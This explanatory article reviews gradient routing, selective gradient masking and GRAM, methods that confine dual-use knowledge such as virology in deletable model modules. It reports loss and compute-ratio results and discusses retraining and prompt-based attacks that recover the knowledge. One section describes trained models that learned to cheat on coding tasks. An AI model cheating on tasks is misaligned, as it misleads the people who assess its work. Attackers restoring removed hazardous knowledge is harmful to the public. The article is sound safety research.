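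A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, gave a less clean separation. The researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and by 1.69 on hazardous biology text, so the neurons were not specific to virology. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on general text and two hazardous texts, after which the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology text but only 0.03 above it on general text. The difference persisted when they left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the routing had affected more than those words.

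### Selective gradient masking, step by step

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues marked a small share of the attention heads and neurons in every layer for the target subject. They then sorted the training text into three groups and treated each differently.

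| Text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | all | marked weights only |
| Labelled as something else | all except the marked weights | all except the marked weights |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

For target text, the method computes every gradient, then sets the gradients of the unmarked weights to zero. For text labelled as something else, it switches off the marked weights, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. It trains on unlabelled text normally. After training, the researchers permanently set the marked weights to zero.

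Cloud and colleagues had instead blocked gradients as they passed back through the network's activations. Shilov and colleagues argue that this disrupts how other weights learn and still lets some information from the target text reach them.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the marked weights

Much of what the model learns from unlabelled text about the target subject ends up in the marked weights, even though that text can update any weight. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that the labelled text first creates useful features in the marked weights. Those features also help the model predict unlabelled text on the same subject, so its errors there are already small, and the other weights have little left to learn.

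Suppose a network has two weights, one marked and one ordinary, and predicts correctly only when they add up to 1. If both start at zero and learn at the same speed, each ends at 0.5, and deleting the marked weight removes half of the prediction. If labelled text has already raised the marked weight to 0.9, the two share the remaining 0.1 equally. They end at 0.95 and 0.05, so deleting the marked weight removes 95% of the prediction.

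Shilov and colleagues measured the leak in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to be removed. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the marked weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of Spanish, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leak was smaller in larger models, but they tested none larger than this one.

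The two-weight example covers only one possible mechanism, in which the model has less left to learn. The marked weights might also take a larger share of the learning that remains. Shilov and colleagues found some evidence for this. With no masks applied, Spanish text produced larger gradients, relative to weight size, in the marked weights than in the others.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found only weak evidence for this second mechanism, and the gradients in their exploratory experiments did not separate as clearly. They were trying to remove a tendency to cheat on tasks from already trained models during further training. The method still worked well in several settings. In one, they trained a 32-billion-weight model on coding examples, about half of which involved cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating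 examples. After they deleted the removable part, the model never cheated on 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30% of those tasks when told to. This was a single training run, and some other runs were less successful, partly because useful skills can also end up in the deleted part.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

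The bilingual test is fairly easy, since English and Spanish have mostly different words. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared selective gradient masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment.

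They measured damage as a compute penalty. A 40% penalty in a subject means an ordinary model could do equally well in that subject with 40% less training. They also retrained each model until it was as good at biology as an ordinary model, and counted the biology tokens this took.

| | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
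|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | about 5% | 92 million |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge because all the models had the same amount of training, so text on other subjects replaced the removed articles.

Masking removed the most biology knowledge. An ordinary model could match the knowledge that remained after about 1% of its training, compared with about 5% for the weak filter. One likely reason is that articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology, which the weak filter leaves in the data but masking can partly confine to the removable part of the model.

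But masking also did much more damage to the neighbouring subjects than the weak filter, with a penalty of 38% compared with 7%. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that, at any given level of performance on those subjects, the masked model performed worse on biology than either filtered model. That is a fair comparison of efficiency, but a developer who cares most about preserving medicine might still choose the weak filter.

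Masking was encouragingly resistant to retraining. Fully restoring biology took 92 million biology tokens after masking, but only 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method. Those 92 million tokens are about two thirds of all the biology in the original data, so an attacker would have to repeat much of the original training on biology. In a separate comparison with filtered models of similar general ability, biology at first came back faster after masking than after weak filtering. Masking may therefore have hidden some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

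A developer might also want to keep the marked weights for trusted users. In the standard version, the model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%, presumably because so few weights could learn from the labelled articles. Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the marked part and let biology update some shared weights. With this sharing, the full model was much better at biology, with a penalty of only 30%. The deletion removed a little less than in the standard version, but the penalty afterwards was still 88%.

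### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for this purpose, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each MLP block has a large core and several small modules, one for each subject that a developer may want to switch off. The layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

Here E₁ is the core and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. The rest of the transformer, including its attention heads, is shared.

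Three settings control how training divides the work:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that text on one of the special subjects updates the shared weights as well as its own module.
- Core robustness is the probability that general text also activates and updates a randomly chosen module, which helps the core work well with modules on or off.
- The auxiliary factor sets how often the model trains on each special subject.

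Roland and colleagues measure performance by a compute ratio. Let L(s) be an ordinary model's loss on a subject after s training steps. Then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

A ratio of 0.5 means the tested model does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. The difference in loss can be small, because most improvement comes early. For example, if loss were inversely proportional to the 0.1 power of training time, a ratio of 0.5 would mean a loss only 7% higher.

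The first test used a model with 26 million weights and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Roland and colleagues compared five profiles, one with only the core and four with one module each, against five separately trained filtered models. The average compute ratio on retained topics was 0.95 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering. On removed topics, it was 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtering.

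The topics differed greatly in how much a model could learn about them from stories on other topics. With only the core on, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines but 0.90 on the topic "Eras". The filtered model, which had never seen a story from either topic, scored almost the same as GRAM on each. So GRAM's high score on "Eras" comes mainly from training on the remaining 44 topics.

Varying the auxiliary spread showed that letting training on the special topics update the shared weights improved the model's command of these topics but made them harder to remove. When this training never updated the shared weights, the compute ratio was 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When it always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89.

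An older design, DEMix, is more modular because it gives each subject its own MLP in every layer, with no common core. In the same stories test, it scored only 0.25 on general topics and 0.18 on retained ones. Roland and colleagues think the scores are low because each MLP has to learn basic language separately, and the special topics provide too little text for that.

### Four dual-use domains

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each GRAM module had a tenth as many neurons as the core.

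The comparison methods included a filtered model with a separate adapter for each domain, and MaxEnt. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while the original model stays frozen. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the target text. The table gives the compute ratios published on Roland and colleagues' project page, averaged over five profiles.

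| | General text | Retained domains | Removed domains | Removed domains after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed the domains about as well as filtering did, with one training run instead of five. MaxEnt appeared to remove the most, but a little retraining restored nearly all of it. The adapters did as well as GRAM, so gradient routing isn't the only way to get this result.

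GRAM may score better on retained domains because it was trained on all four domains together, while each filtered model was trained on at most one. Roland and colleagues suggest that learning transferred between domains. But GRAM also trained on the special domains three or four times as often as their share of the data would imply, which could explain at least some of the difference.

The removed domains vary widely around their average. With only the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Lisp has an unusual syntax that is hard to learn from other code. Cybersecurity papers probably have much more in common with the general papers, code and web text, so the model keeps most of its ability to predict them when the cybersecurity module is deleted. A subject can therefore have its own module and still depend mostly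 on shared parts.

GRAM worked better than the adapters when several modules were on at once. With all four on, its ratio for virology fell only from 0.985 to 0.948, though its ratio for general text also fell, from 0.960 to 0.902. With all four adapters on, the filtered model's ratio for virology fell from 0.951 to 0.780. One training run of GRAM can therefore give 16 usable combinations of its four modules.

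GRAM also did better than filtering and adapters when labels were missing. In a test on a model with 400 million weights, Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module active, while the other methods treated it as general text. The compute ratio for removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. This result is what we would expect from absorption, although the researchers did not test the mechanism directly. After retraining, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, which narrowed its advantage.

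### Larger models and small attacks

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, keeping only the general text and virology. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the compute ratio on removed domains fell from 0.70 to 0.42 for GRAM and from 0.67 to 0.42 for filtering. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn domain-specific details.

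Although the ratios fall as models grow, Roland and colleagues found that larger models were still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. Each ratio compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size. If danger depends on absolute ability, a larger model with its modules deleted could be more dangerous than a small model with its modules intact. The results at 2 and 5 billion weights each come from a single training run.

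Larger models were also harder to retrain on the removed domains. At 50 million weights, retraining restored the domains completely, while at 5 billion, it raised GRAM's ratio only from 0.42 to 0.45. But the attacker always had the same 512 passages per domain, or about half a million tokens. This was about 22% of a domain's original text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest, so part of the improvement comes from a relatively weaker attack. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more text or computing power to recover some of the ability, even from a filtered model.

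### Do modules form without labels?

Removing a subject would be easier if networks formed suitable modules by themselves. Mixture-of-experts models already have their neurons in separate groups, which makes them look promising, but their routers learn to choose experts that improve predictions, and nothing requires them to sort text by subject.

Roland and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. One found that the text for a given task goes mostly to a few experts, which is useful for training those experts further. The other found no reliable separation by domain. Spreading the work evenly among experts doesn't make them specialize. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026), subtitled "Balanced Usage Is Not Expert Specialization", adds a training objective that favours sending examples to the same expert when they would change the model in similar ways. The resulting groups of examples may be more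 coherent, but they need not match a subject that a developer wants to remove.

Another approach is to limit the connections inside a network. In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, most weights are forced to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. This makes the circuits for simple tasks smaller and easier to understand, but two small circuits can still share important parts. Roland and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Golechha and colleagues trained networks to form clusters of neurons with little interaction between clusters. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised in particular tasks.

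The group lasso separated two families of parity tasks, but only when the researchers trained on the task they wanted to keep. In all these cases, someone has to specify which abilities belong together. Gradient routing does this directly with labels, which may be why it has produced more usable modules than methods that let the division emerge during training.

### What deleting a module leaves behind

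The dependence on labels is also a weakness. The tests with missing labels chose which ones to hide at random, so the labelled text was representative of the rest. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous advice in unusual wording or in the middle of a harmless document. The marked weights may then never learn the features they need to absorb that text. Ward and colleagues warn that the same problem applies to behaviour, since deleting a part that learned one form of cheating may leave other forms intact.

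Even with perfect labels, a model can work out dangerous information from harmless text. Cloud and colleagues point out that a model might learn enough from general biology to help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering out all the relevant biology would make the model useless for biology. They hope gradient routing can isolate a smaller set of abilities, but acknowledge that removing one may necessarily harm others entangled with it.

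A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. In the comments on a post by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning or rederive what they lack. Someone replied that it would, because the user would have to put a lot of virology into the prompt, which takes more computing power and which a developer could notice. The developer could notice only if it runs the model, because nobody can monitor prompts to a model whose weights are public.

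Open-weight models are nevertheless one of the method's main potential uses, because a developer could delete the modules before releasing the weights. AE Studio, the company that led the research, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named the method as a promising way to make such models safer.

The evidence so far comes from loss on text, which usually tracks practical ability but does not measure whether a model can help with a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would strengthen the separation or erode it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.
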